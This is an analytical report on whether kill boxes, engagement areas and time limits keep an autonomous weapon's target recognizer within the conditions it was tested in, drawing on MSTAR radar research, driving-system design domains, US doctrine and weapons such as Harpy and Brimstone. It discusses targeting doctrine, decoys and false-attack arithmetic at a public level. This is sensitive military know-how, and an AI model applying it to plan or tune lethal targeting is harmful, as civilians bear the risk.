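# Kill boxes, time limits and the tested conditions of autonomous weapons' target recognizers

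## Target recognizers and the conditions they are tested in

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same wording, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as the model of the standard view. The definition is broad enough to cover landmines, anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors that armies have owned for decades.

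A commander sets the area and period in which an autonomous weapon may search and attack. The area may be a kill box, a block of ground and air that different forces may fire into with little further coordination. The makers of the weapon's target recognizer tested it on certain vehicles, over certain ground and in certain weather, and the error rates they measured hold for those conditions. The question is whether limits on area and time keep the weapon within those conditions.

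A hypothetical loitering weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack, recognizes armoured vehicles. Its maker tested it over open ground, in clear daylight, with few civilian vehicles about. A commander orders it into an area 10 km by 10 km for one hour. The order sets the area's boundaries and the start and end times, but does not cover trees, dust, dusk or traffic on the road to the next town.

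### From sensor data to an attack

With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a person decides where and when to apply force. Richard Moyes, in the discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019) for the British organisation Article 36, distinguishes such weapons from those that apply force to a "what". A person sends out one of these weapons, and sensor data determine where and when it attacks. Somebody must therefore have encoded the "what" in advance. Moyes calls the result a target profile, the set of conditions under which the weapon applies force, some or all of which concern what its sensors receive. The profile in an anti-personnel mine may be no more than a weight above 10 kg pressing on a spring. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg. Certain torpedoes respond to sound, and some anti-armour munitions respond to the shape of a heat source.

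A profile rarely matches exactly the things the commander wants to hit. A profile of objects weighing more than 10 kg, for example, also includes sheep. Moyes describes a weapon that reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander who uses it to destroy enemy armour may do great harm where military and civilian vehicles share an area, and needs to know beforehand that civilian engines fit the profile. A narrower profile lowers that risk but may exclude a real tank with a cold engine.

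The loitering weapon's recognizer is more elaborate than a mine's spring. It is the sensor software that decides whether an object matches the kind of target the weapon may attack. Developers now often build such software by machine learning, showing a model many labelled images and adjusting its parameters until it labels them well. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and those parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation. An engineer can work out a mine's target profile from its spring, but has to find out what falls inside a learned model's profile largely by testing.

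*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, 2004) describes the usual steps for finding targets in radar images. One image may cover a square kilometre or more. A fast program called the pre-screener first cuts out pieces of a few hundred square metres that contain something resembling a target. The recognizer then estimates the probability that each piece contains a target, and a threshold converts that estimate into a match or no match. In the paper's set-up, human analysts then reviewed the results. In an autonomous weapon, a match leads to an attack unless another rule in the system blocks it.

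Two rates describe how well a recognizer works. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it matches. The false-attack rate is the chance that the weapon attacks a given false target it encounters. A false target is an object that is not a lawful or intended target but that a recognizer may mistake for one. If testers present 200 armoured vehicles and the recognizer matches 180, the detection rate is 90%. If they present 1,000 trucks, tractors and sheds and it matches ten, the false-attack rate is 1%. Neither rate means much without the other, because lowering the threshold for a match tends to raise both. Wise and colleagues therefore compare recognizers by the curve of detections against false alarms across all thresholds.

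### Why a measured rate belongs to its test

The 1% in that example is an average over a thousand particular objects, recorded from particular angles in particular light, so it depends on the test as well as the recognizer. If the testers had used more trucks and fewer sheds, or tested in fog, they would probably have measured a different figure for the same software.

Engineers have always faced this problem, but learned models make it worse. The Department of Defense guidebook says these models are sensitive to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complex ways, which makes it harder for testers to generalize from particular tests. Its companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), says that black-box components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". The loitering weapon might do worse over woodland than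 in its trials, or about as well. The trials did not measure its performance there, so a commander cannot assume that the 1% figure holds.

### MSTAR and the vocabulary of operating conditions

Many of the terms used to describe this problem come from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), an American research programme of the 1990s. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, paid for it, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory managed it. The programme used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path into an image of the ground.

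MSTAR's designers wanted its software to work from models rather than a library of stored images. A recognizer that compares new images with measured examples is confined to the scenarios in its library, as Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*. The MSTAR software would take a hypothesis about the vehicle and its orientation, predict the features that such a vehicle should produce in a radar image, and compare them with the features it extracted from the actual image. If the radar angle changed or the tank had turned its turret, the software could adjust the prediction without new training images.

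To find out whether this worked, the programme needed tests harder than the usual ones. Keydel and colleagues call these the extended operating conditions and describe them as a reflection of real battlefields. They include:

- changes in the radar's depression angle (how steeply it looks down) and squint angle (how far it looks forward or back of straight sideways);
- articulation, such as a turned turret or a raised gun;
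- configuration, meaning equipment added or removed;
- obscuration, where something hides part of the vehicle;
- differences between individual vehicles of one type.

The MSTAR programme had its software independently evaluated at regular intervals. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) draws on three years of these evaluations to discuss, among other things, how to choose the test conditions.

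Researchers sort operating conditions into three groups, which Wise and colleagues call target, sensing and environment. For the loitering weapon, target conditions include the model of armoured vehicle, its added armour and the position of its turret. Sensing conditions include height, viewing angle and camera quality, and environment conditions include the ground, vegetation, weather and nearby objects. In *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007) add the recognizer's training as a fourth category and point out that the conditions that matter vary with the type of sensor. Darkness, for example, makes an ordinary camera useless but does not affect radar.

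*Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) gives an older scheme, which divides facts into three groups: those the recognizer is meant to determine, such as the type of vehicle; those available to it at the time, such as the depression angle; and "noise factors" that it is neither given nor meant to determine, such as a dent in the hull. The distinction is also useful for orders, because a commander can look up the hour of sunset but would find it much harder to learn how many tractors are out on a given afternoon.

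The public knows MSTAR mainly as a set of images, which an aircraft with a Sandia National Laboratories radar collected near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images of 23 individual objects, nearly all of them vehicles. The set is thirty years old and does not show how well current weapons perform, but it is still in use. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key academic benchmark of the past three decades.

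In that benchmark, "standard" and "extended" operating conditions have fairly precise meanings. Under standard conditions, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds that the serial numbers in the two sets match, so the recognizer is tested on the same vehicles it was trained on, seen from two degrees lower. Under extended conditions, the test images differ more from the training images. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), these conditions consist of test angles of 30° and 45°, other versions of a vehicle, and added noise. Neither these conditions nor those that Keydel and colleagues listed in 1996 include civilian traffic. However, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar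 Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that researchers kept inventing their own set-ups under the same two names, which makes their results hard to compare.

The survey also describes a flaw in the MSTAR images that can make a recognizer's measured rate depend heavily on the test site. The backgrounds correlate so strongly with the vehicles that a recognizer can score high even when the target is absent from the scene. Such a recognizer has learned features of the ground in Alabama and Florida, where the images were taken. It could fail on ground it has not seen, even though its benchmark score was measured correctly.

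### Three kinds of validity condition

A validity condition is a circumstance, such as open ground or clear air, under which the recognizer's measured error rates hold. The research families sort circumstances by where they arise. Sorting them by how they affect the errors is more useful for a question about boundaries.

Suppose the false targets in an area fall into several types: sheds, trucks, tractors and so on. Write *w* for the share of each type among the false targets the weapon meets, and *f* for the chance that the weapon attacks one object of that type. The overall false-attack rate is then

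*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Clutter, weather and viewing angle change each object's *f*, the recognizer's error on that object. Clutter is everything in the scene that is not a target but affects what the sensor receives. A truck that the recognizer easily rejects on a bare field may look different under branches, through dust or from straight overhead.

Civilian traffic changes the *w*'s, the mix of objects the weapon meets. In an invented example, nine in ten false targets in the trials were sheds and rocks, which the weapon attacked 0.2% of the time, and one in ten was a truck, which it attacked 5% of the time. The overall rate was 0.68%. In the commander's area half the false targets are trucks, so the rate rises to 2.6%, nearly four times as high, even though the software, the clear sky and the attack rate for each type of object are unchanged.

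Decoys, which are objects built or placed to fall inside the target profile, are a condition that an enemy chooses. A good decoy's *f* approaches the detection rate, because the recognizer cannot tell it from a real target. The enemy also decides how many decoys to set out, and so controls their *w*. Unlike weather or traffic, an enemy has an interest in the outcome and may learn where the weapon is going to search.

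These categories overlap somewhat, since a rock counts as clutter if it hides half a tank but as a false target if it stands alone. But test designers already separate clutter from false targets. Wise and colleagues built ten test "missions" of 120 images each from MSTAR data. Their "hard clutter" mission keeps the baseline's proportions but replaces its background with small buildings, vehicles and other isolated man-made objects. Their "confusers" mission keeps the baseline's background, adds a truck and a bulldozer, and raises the share of such misleading objects from 10% to 30%. None of the ten missions includes an opponent who responds to the weapon.

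Wise and colleagues count that truck and that bulldozer as non-targets. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* includes the same two among its ten classes of ground target, because its task is to name the vehicle. A high score at naming vehicles is therefore no evidence of a low false-attack rate. To measure that rate, someone has to decide which classes are to be attacked, and then test the recognizer on many objects that belong to none of the listed classes.

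### Conditions hold jointly

Suppose the maker of the loitering weapon adds trials in woodland, all of them at night with a thermal camera. The recognizer has now been tested in daylight and in woodland, but not in woodland by day. Sunlight through leaves breaks up a vehicle's outline, and neither the daylight trials in the open nor the night trials among trees measure how that affects the error rate. The tested range is therefore the full set of combinations of conditions in which somebody has validated the recognizer, rather than a list of separate conditions.

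The MSTAR images have gaps of this sort. They include vehicles with turned turrets and open hatches, and views at 15° to 17°, but no turned turrets at those angles, so Wise and colleagues had to leave articulated vehicles out of their standard missions. The public background scenes come only from the 1995 collection in Alabama, while many of the vehicles were imaged in Florida. When they divided up the data, Wise and colleagues assumed, perhaps correctly, that the difference between the two collections was not a significant operating condition.

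Such gaps are hard to avoid, because combinations multiply. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for the number of randomly drawn test cases that a tester needs in order to estimate a small failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*:

*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² *p*

where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. To pin down a false-attack rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes some 1,540 false targets. That is for one combination. Three kinds of ground, two of light, three of weather and three viewing angles make 54 combinations, and about 83,000 test cases. The whole public MSTAR set has about a fifth as many target images, and they show the same 23 objects over and over. A maker can save effort by assuming that some conditions do not interact, that haze costs the same accuracy over sand as over grass. The assumption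 may well be right in a given case. It is still an assumption, and it belongs in the description of what the maker tested.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the set of operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". This definition, the one in general use, comes from the standards body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it. A note to the entry lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

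Geography and time of day are thus separate items from the environment, and the University of York's safety guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, lists them on separate lines. A designer who has written "inside the ring road, 9 to 5" has filled in two of the lines but must still fill in the ones on weather and traffic. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a catalogue of standard terms, gives two examples that show how differently a designer can draw the limits. One is a system for any controlled-access motorway in good repair, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The second looks much more like a military order. But an operator who runs a shuttle in one district can drive its streets for months before carrying passengers, and so learn fairly well what the district contains, while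 a commander sending a weapon behind enemy lines can seldom do the same.

Wiesbrock, who works on testing software for automatic trains, argues that a list of limits is not enough to describe a domain, because the proportions of the situations within it also matter. Suppose a program recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Both stayed inside the domain and measured correctly, but their results differ because they used different mixtures. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, a test using that ratio would give 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to every class of situation in the domain, which makes the domain a distribution as well as a list. In 2007, Kahler and colleagues set out to do something similar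 for target recognition by modeling how operating conditions are distributed in the "real world".

The classes have to be fine enough for this to work. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing them until samples from the same class are likely to have the same failure rate. "Open ground" would fail that rule if the loitering weapon did well over stubble and badly over snow. An average across classes can also hide a high failure rate in one of them. In Wiesbrock's example, a railway requires that its system miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. A system that misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate, but light-skinned people far less often, still passes on average. Wiesbrock therefore proposes requiring the system to meet the limit for each group separately. A weapon's buyer could do the same for each kind of ground.

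The same arithmetic applies to weapons, though the comparison needs some care because a train runs on a known track and nobody places dummies on it to fool the camera. The arithmetic helps distinguish two failures that look alike from the outside. If the commander's area holds the same sorts of objects as the trials but in different proportions, the maker can re-weight the old results, provided the records show the error rate for each sort. An analyst with such records can work out the 2.6% for the truck-filled area. If the area holds a combination that the trials never included, such as woodland by day, no calculation from the existing trials will produce a figure. Wiesbrock's formal requirement is that the tests include every class that occurs in the domain with more than negligible probability.

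An order changes the distribution of situations again. To judge a system under particular restrictions, Wiesbrock keeps only the situations that satisfy them and recalculates their probabilities. The commander's choice of area and hour restricts the loitering weapon's domain in the same way. What remains might be empty steppe at noon, which is close to the trial conditions, or a market town when farmers are driving home, which is so rare in the whole domain that the maker gave it a handful of test cases or none. The coordinates don't show how much woodland, dust and traffic the area contains at that hour, so whoever signs the order has to learn this from another source.

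## What kill boxes, engagement areas and time limits are made to control

Kill boxes, engagement areas and time limits are control measures: boundaries in space or time, set in orders, that specify where and when weapons may fire. Staffs introduced each one to deal with a particular practical problem, and that problem largely determines which conditions the boundary controls. American forces devised the kill box, for example, for crewed aircraft, mainly to keep them and friendly artillery from interfering with each other.

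### From map squares to a fire support measure

In the late 1970s, planners in South Korea and West Germany laid a grid over the map so that they could control airspace quickly, and called its squares kill boxes. They used them to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), an article for the Air Land Sea Application Center, which produces tactical manuals shared by the US services.

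*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) begins its history with the Gulf War of 1991, when a kill box measured 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Over Kuwait, that is 30 nautical miles from north to south and about 26 from east to west, because meridians converge towards the poles. One box there covered about 2,700 km², slightly more than Luxembourg. The boxes lay beyond the fire support coordination line. Aircraft need the land commander's agreement to attack short of that line. Air Force crews known as killer scouts found targets in particular boxes and kept the aircraft there clear of one another.

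Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the air arm of US Central Command labelled every such square in the theatre a kill box and divided each into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles. A keypad in southern Iraq covered about 300 km², three times the area in the loitering weapon's order. Aircraft attacked ground forces in "open" boxes, where, as Neuenswander and colleagues explain, the land forces kept their shells and rockets below an agreed altitude. A box that was not open could be used for any purpose. For example, a controller might send a crew to "kill box 18I for refueling".

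This double use confused people, and after the invasion officers from the different services recommended a separate reference grid with smaller squares. They also wanted aircraft to go to a kill box only to attack something. Some thought the name too barbaric, but it was kept. The resulting manual, first published in June 2005, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, one of the lines and areas that mark where a unit may fire freely and where it must ask first.

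The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Employment* (2005), a draft from the previous month, describes two types of kill box. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, but artillery may not fire into or through it unless the air component agrees. In a purple kill box, artillery may fire too, and the commander separates shells from aircraft by altitude, time or lateral distance.

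The draft also has terms for a box's status. An established box is open to fire unless someone closes all or part of it, and it is "active" while aircraft are flying in it or weapons are landing in it. In one example, a commander asks for a box from 02:00 to 17:00 and closes one keypad from 10:30 to 11:00. These terms all concern who is shooting and who might be in the way.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their own definition of "kill box" in 2006. The 2009 edition of the manual based kill boxes on the new Global Area Reference System, whose smallest squares measure five minutes of latitude by five minutes of longitude, or about 75 km² over southern Iraq. This allowed much smaller boxes, although commanders could still use larger ones.

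In 2020 the Army and the Air Force asked for a review, which found that the 2014 and 2018 editions of the kill box manual contained instructions that nobody could carry out on the systems in use. The software behind the airspace control order, the document that tells a force how its airspace is divided, used a 2004 message format that had no code for a kill box, so units had been improvising. In December 2021 the Air Land Sea Application Center tested a new standard on the services' live systems, and Fillman and DeFore recommended that every kill box appear on the airspace control order, since otherwise some units would not know it existed. The next edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), came out that October with restricted distribution.

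Fillman and DeFore write that the "entire purpose" of a kill box is to represent coordination that has already taken place, so that crews can attack sooner. The 2021 test focused on whether the services' systems could send out and process the airspace control order. The U.S. Air Force has since revised its doctrine to clarify how aircraft attack within a kill box short of the fire support coordination line. The same revision added a discussion of lessons from the war in Ukraine.

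### What a kill box permits

A component commander, who heads the land, air, maritime or special operations part of a joint force, sets up a kill box after consulting the commanders above, below and alongside. The order gives its type, start time and duration. Aircraft may then attack surface targets inside it without further coordination with that commander and without terminal attack control. In that procedure, a trained controller clears an aircraft to release its weapons, usually because friendly troops are close.

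In return, aircraft without a task in the box may not fly through it while it is active, and ground troops should not enter. If a reconnaissance patrol must be there, the 2005 draft requires the commander either to close the box or to draw a no-fire area around the patrol. The no-fire area takes priority over the kill box. A crew can attack quickly because friendly forces have already been cleared from the area.

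A kill box has not been cleared of civilians, and permission to attack inside it is not based on the assumption that it has. Under the 2005 draft, setting up the box automatically gives crews "engagement authority", but they must still follow the rules of engagement, limits on collateral damage and the requirement for positive identification, which means establishing that an object is a lawful target before attacking it. The draft also advises planners to check whether the rules of engagement "unduly" restrict attacks in kill boxes and to ask for changes if so. A commander who opens a box may therefore also loosen the rules, but only by a separate decision.

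The Joint Chiefs of Staff spelled this out later in the joint publications, which bind all the services. The kill box entry in *Joint Fire Support* (2010) has no warning about rules of engagement, though other pages cover identification and collateral damage at some length. *Joint Interdiction* (2016) added that fires in a kill box "must comply" with the rules of engagement and the law of war. The 2019 edition of *Joint Fire Support* changed "must" to "should", which cannot weaken a legal duty, and kept the next sentence from *Joint Interdiction*: "designation of a kill box is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area".

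They attach the same sentence to the free-fire area, which sounds like the most permissive measure. Any weapon system may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, and aircraft may drop unwanted bombs there. The commander waives only that coordination, and the crew still has to identify its target.

In the 2010 volume, the Joint Chiefs define combat identification as characterizing a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". In a kill box, aircrew attack without an outside controller and do this identification themselves. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into the same box, its recognizer must do it instead. The box may be properly authorized even though the weapon's maker never tested the recognizer on the terrain inside it.

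Estimating collateral damage in a kill box raises a similar difficulty. The Joint Chiefs treat this estimate as a step in developing a target, and a staff can make one for a known bridge or depot. But in a kill box the target is often a vehicle that nobody has found yet. The staff can estimate in advance how many people live in the area, but the crew has to see what is next to the vehicle at the moment of attack.

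Some control measures do protect civilians. The 2010 volume lists populations, critical infrastructure and religious and cultural sites among the things fire support measures protect. The 2019 edition warns that civilians may die if staffs fail to base measures on the no-strike list, the register of places and objects that forces may not attack. A staff can put a no-fire area around a hospital inside a kill box. This works well for things that stay in place, but it doesn't protect a bus on the road between two no-fire areas.

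*Joint Interdiction* covers terrain and weather in its chapter on planning. It describes how vegetation, time of day, bad weather and temperature can hide targets and degrade weapons, and it recommends forecasting "thermal crossover", the times when a target and its background look equally warm to a heat sensor. It also notes that deception can affect many kinds of sensor. The kill box appears in the chapter on execution, as a device for coordinating fires. A careful staff will use both the planning advice and the kill box, but if fog forms after planning has finished, the box stays open until somebody closes it.

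### How a commander builds an engagement area

An engagement area is ground that a commander chooses and prepares in order to trap and destroy an enemy force. In US Army doctrine, it is used mostly in defence. The commander who sets it usually leads the company or battalion that will fire into it, and is therefore much closer to the ground than a component commander working from a map of a whole theatre.

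To build an engagement area, the commander first studies the terrain to work out which routes the enemy could take. The commander then works out how the enemy would probably use them, including its formation, speed and lead vehicles, and only then decides where to destroy it. Suppose the most likely route runs down a shallow valley with a stream across it, and the commander picks a stretch 2 km long and 1 km wide beyond the stream.

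Soldiers next plan obstacles such as ditches, wire and mines. An obstacle may stop the enemy's vehicles, slow them, or turn them towards ground where more weapons can reach them. The soldiers site weapons to cover the obstacles, and ideally somebody drives the enemy's route while the gunners check that they can see the vehicle all the way. In the valley this might reveal a fold in the ground that hides a tank for 200 metres. The commander can then move a weapon or plan to drop mortar rounds into the fold.

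The soldiers then mark target reference points, which are either features everyone can recognize, such as a barn or a road junction, or panels they put out themselves. They measure the range to each. A leader can use these points to assign one platoon the vehicles left of the barn and another the vehicles to the right. The commander also sets triggers, the events that start the firing, such as the third vehicle crossing the stream. Observers watch the triggers and the obstacles, with backups in case they are killed or cannot see, and the whole unit rehearses.

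By the end, the soldiers know far more about these 2 km² than a staff normally knows about a 300 km² keypad. They have looked at the ground from the direction and distances they will fire from. They know what the background looks like with no enemy in front of it, and they have a fair idea of which side of a vehicle will face them. These facts correspond to operating conditions in the recognizer research, namely ground cover, viewing angle, distance and the target's orientation. If the loitering weapon's maker had tested it over similar valleys from similar angles, this commander could say so with some confidence.

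Unlike a grid square, the trigger makes fire depend on an event that a person observes, so an observer who sees three farm trucks at the stream instead of three armoured vehicles can withhold the signal. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon before the trigger event and leaves it to search loses this benefit, unless an observer watches the ground and can still call the weapon off.

Planners of kill boxes also begin with an intelligence study of the area, and a commander can study a small kill box as closely as an engagement area. But the doctrine does not require such close study for a kill box, and the staff often cannot reach the ground because most kill boxes cover land that the enemy holds, whereas a defender preparing an engagement area has held the ground for days.

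Even a well-prepared engagement area leaves some conditions uncontrolled. The weather can change overnight, and the first salvo raises dust and leaves burning wrecks that a heat sensor has to distinguish from live targets. Refugees may come down the same road as the enemy. The Army designed the procedure for human gunners, so any gain for a recognizer is inferred from the geometry, and measuring it would require trials with the weapon.

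### Time limits in the order and in the weapon

The phrase "for one hour" in an order can refer to how long a control measure is in force, how long a weapon can stay in the air, or when the weapon switches itself off. People set these limits for different reasons, and they may not match.

The order states the period in force, which lets other units plan around the measure. For example, artillery can resume firing through the airspace at 15:00, or a battalion can move into the area at 15:30. On the specimen map in the Joint Chiefs' 2019 edition, a restrictive fire area lasts two days, and a free-fire area has either an eight-hour window or only a start time. A measure with only a start time stays in force until somebody cancels it.

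An aircraft's endurance depends on its fuel or battery. Engineers usually want more endurance because a weapon that can circle for longer finds more targets. Endurance also limits how long the weapon can search, but that limit comes from the aircraft's design and is unrelated to how long the recognizer's test conditions are likely to last.

A self-destruction mechanism blows the weapon up or crashes it after a set time or when it has found no target. Self-deactivation makes the weapon harmless by letting an essential part, typically the battery, run down. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires electronic versions of both in the small class of sensor-guided submunitions that it does not ban. These features are meant to avoid leaving live explosives on the ground for someone to find later, and some mines have them for the same reason. Designers of expensive weapons also want to prevent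 enemy engineers from studying one that lands intact behind enemy lines.

Problems arise when the limits don't match. Suppose the order is in force from 14:00 to 15:00, and a crew launches a loitering weapon with two hours' endurance at 14:40. Unless somebody has programmed the end time into it, the weapon can keep searching until 16:40, an hour and forty minutes after the commander's permission expired. The crew of an aircraft would hear by radio that the box had closed.

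Closing a kill box early is even harder. In the 2005 example, the commander closes one keypad for half an hour in the middle of the day, presumably because someone needs to be there. A weapon without a data link would not receive notice of the closure, so its only dependable time limit is one that its crew loads before launch. The 2021 tests also confirmed that, even with the new standard, staffs at every level still have to track by hand which kill boxes are open or closed.

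Ending a search on time prevents an attack on the battalion that moves in at 15:30, but it has less effect on what happens before the search ends. If dust rises at 14:10, the weapon may have fifty minutes left to search through it, even if all the clocks are synchronized.

### Limits built into weapons that search

For decades, armies have had weapons that search for their own targets, and the makers of several built geographic limits into them. Israel Aerospace Industries designed the Harpy, a loitering weapon, to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew programs a search area and launches it from a truck behind the front. The Harpy circles over that area until its receiver detects a type of radar signal it is meant to attack, then dives at the source. If the radar switches off in time, the Harpy can abandon the dive and resume circling. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself over an area that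 the crew chose beforehand.

The Harpy's search area mainly compensates for missing intelligence, since the crew knows roughly where the enemy keeps radars but not exactly where, or when they will transmit. Long endurance helps because an operator who hears a Harpy overhead may keep the radar off for hours. The maker advertises up to nine hours for the current model. The self-destruct area is needed because the aircraft can run out of fuel with its warhead still live. The Harpy's target profile consists of radio emissions, so its limits did not have to account for vegetation or traffic. The same limits could provide much less assurance for a weapon that recognizes vehicles by camera.

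Brimstone is closer to the hypothetical case. The British missile maker MBDA developed it for the Royal Air Force to attack columns of armoured vehicles. Its radar seeker compares the returns from objects on the ground with the pattern expected from a tank or similar vehicle. The crew can set the missile to start searching only after it has passed a chosen point, and to accept targets only within a chosen area. If it finds no match there, it destroys itself. Delaying the search protects friendly tanks when the missile has to fly over them to reach the enemy's, because the two may well look alike to its radar.

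Brimstone relied on its seeker to reject cars, buses and buildings. That was apparently not enough for the war in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians drove the same vehicles down the same roads and the rules of engagement required a person to select each target. The missile could already confine its search to a box, but in 2008 the Royal Air Force brought in a version with an additional laser seeker so that the crew could mark the particular vehicle they wanted to hit.

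American anti-radiation missiles got their zones after a different kind of failure. The AGM-88 HARM homes on radar emissions, and early versions had little to guide them once a radar stopped transmitting. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a NATO aircraft fired a HARM at a Yugoslav radar, and the missile hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria. Nobody was killed. A later version, the AGM-88E, added satellite navigation and a second seeker, and the aircrew can define zones where the missile may strike and zones it must avoid.

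A crew can use those zones to keep a stray missile out of a neutral country or away from a friendly radar whose position they know. How reliably the missile keeps to them is not public. Within the permitted zone the missile still depends on its seekers, and the boundary would not protect a civilian radar that sufficiently resembled a military one unless the crew had put an avoidance zone around it.

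The settings in all three weapons are positions, distances and times, which a missile can measure with its own inertial or satellite navigator. The navigator cannot measure whether the ground below resembles the test range, so the crew has to judge that before launch.

The table shows whether each measure controls each variable. "Yes" means the measure controls the variable by design, and "partly" means it does so in some cases. "By choice" means a commander can pick the place or hour with the variable in mind, but the measure does not require it.

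| Measure | Friendly forces | Airspace | Terrain | Clutter | Weather | Civilians | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill box | yes | yes | by choice | by choice | no | by choice | no |
| No-fire area | yes | no | no | no | no | partly: fixed sites | no |
| Engagement area | yes | no | yes | partly | no | partly: observers can hold fire | partly: observers may see them placed |
| Period in force | yes | yes | no | no | by choice | by choice | no |
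| Endurance | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Self-destruction | partly: ends the search | partly: ends the flight | no | no | no | partly: fewer live remnants | no |
| Search area or impact zones set in the weapon | yes | no | by choice | by choice | no | partly: known places | no |

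## What it means for a boundary to track a test condition

A commander who puts a kill box over bare steppe has matched one of the recognizer's test conditions, open ground. That match will hold all day because the terrain will not change in that time. If the box also contains no civilian vehicles at 08:00, it matches another test condition, but a dozen may have entered by 10:00 with no change to the order.

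A boundary tracks a condition when something, such as the terrain, the calendar or a soldier at a roadblock, keeps the condition within the tested range for as long as the boundary is in force. A boundary also tracks a condition if a commander cancels the boundary as soon as the condition leaves that range, provided the cancellation reaches the weapon.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that target recognition performance "rapidly deteriorates" as scenes become more cluttered and the weather worsens. Newer recognizers may well lose less performance in these conditions, but a commander needs to know how much they still lose.

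### Coverage and the error rate inside the boundary

Coverage, written *q*, is the share of the weapon's encounters inside the boundary that fall within the tested range. For a false-attack rate, the encounters to count are those with false targets. Let *e*ᵢₙ be the false-attack rate within the tested range and *e*ₒᵤₜ the rate outside it. The rate inside the boundary is then

*q*·*e*ᵢₙ + (1 − *q*)·*e*ₒᵤₜ

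Suppose the loitering weapon meets 1,000 false targets over many missions, 800 of them in conditions that its maker tested. If *e*ᵢₙ is 1%, it attacks 8 of those 800. If *e*ₒᵤₜ is 10%, it attacks 20 of the other 200. In total it attacks 28 false targets, or 2.8%, which is nearly three times the rate the maker measured. More than 70% of these wrong attacks happen in untested conditions, although only a fifth of the encounters do.

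Usually nobody knows *e*ₒᵤₜ, because nobody has tested the recognizer under those conditions. A staff that wants a defensible figure has to assume the worst case, in which the recognizer attacks every false target it meets outside the tested range. The bound then becomes *q*·*e*ᵢₙ + (1 − *q*), which is 20.8% for the same weapon.

That is surely too pessimistic for most recognizers, but the staff needs evidence before it can use a lower number. Even a small test helps. If testers show the recognizer 30 false targets in the missing conditions and it attacks none, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of attacking false targets in those conditions is below about 10%. (For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*.) This lowers the overall bound from 20.8% to about 2.8%, as long as the 30 targets are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet.

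The tested rate holds only for the testers' mix of objects, so even full coverage does not guarantee it. In the invented example of sheds and trucks, the rate rose from 0.68% to 2.6% even though coverage was 100%.

A maker who tries to fill gaps in the tested range can run into the same problem. To limit the number of tests, makers often use combinatorial testing, in which a tester picks a small set of cases so that, for instance, every pair of conditions occurs at least once. Wiesbrock objects that the results are not valid for a learned system unless the tester also knows how often each situation occurs in use. The extra cases widen the tested range, but the average error rate is then taken over a mix of situations that may not match any real setting. A cautious staff can replace *e*ᵢₙ with the highest error rate that the maker measured for any class of object. With 5% for trucks and coverage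 of 80%, the bound is 24%.

### A village inside a good average

Coverage is measured in encounters, not land area, and false targets are rarely spread evenly over the ground. If the same 10 km by 10 km area has a 3 km² village in one corner and fields everywhere else, and the maker tested the recognizer only over fields, then 97% of the land lies within the tested range.

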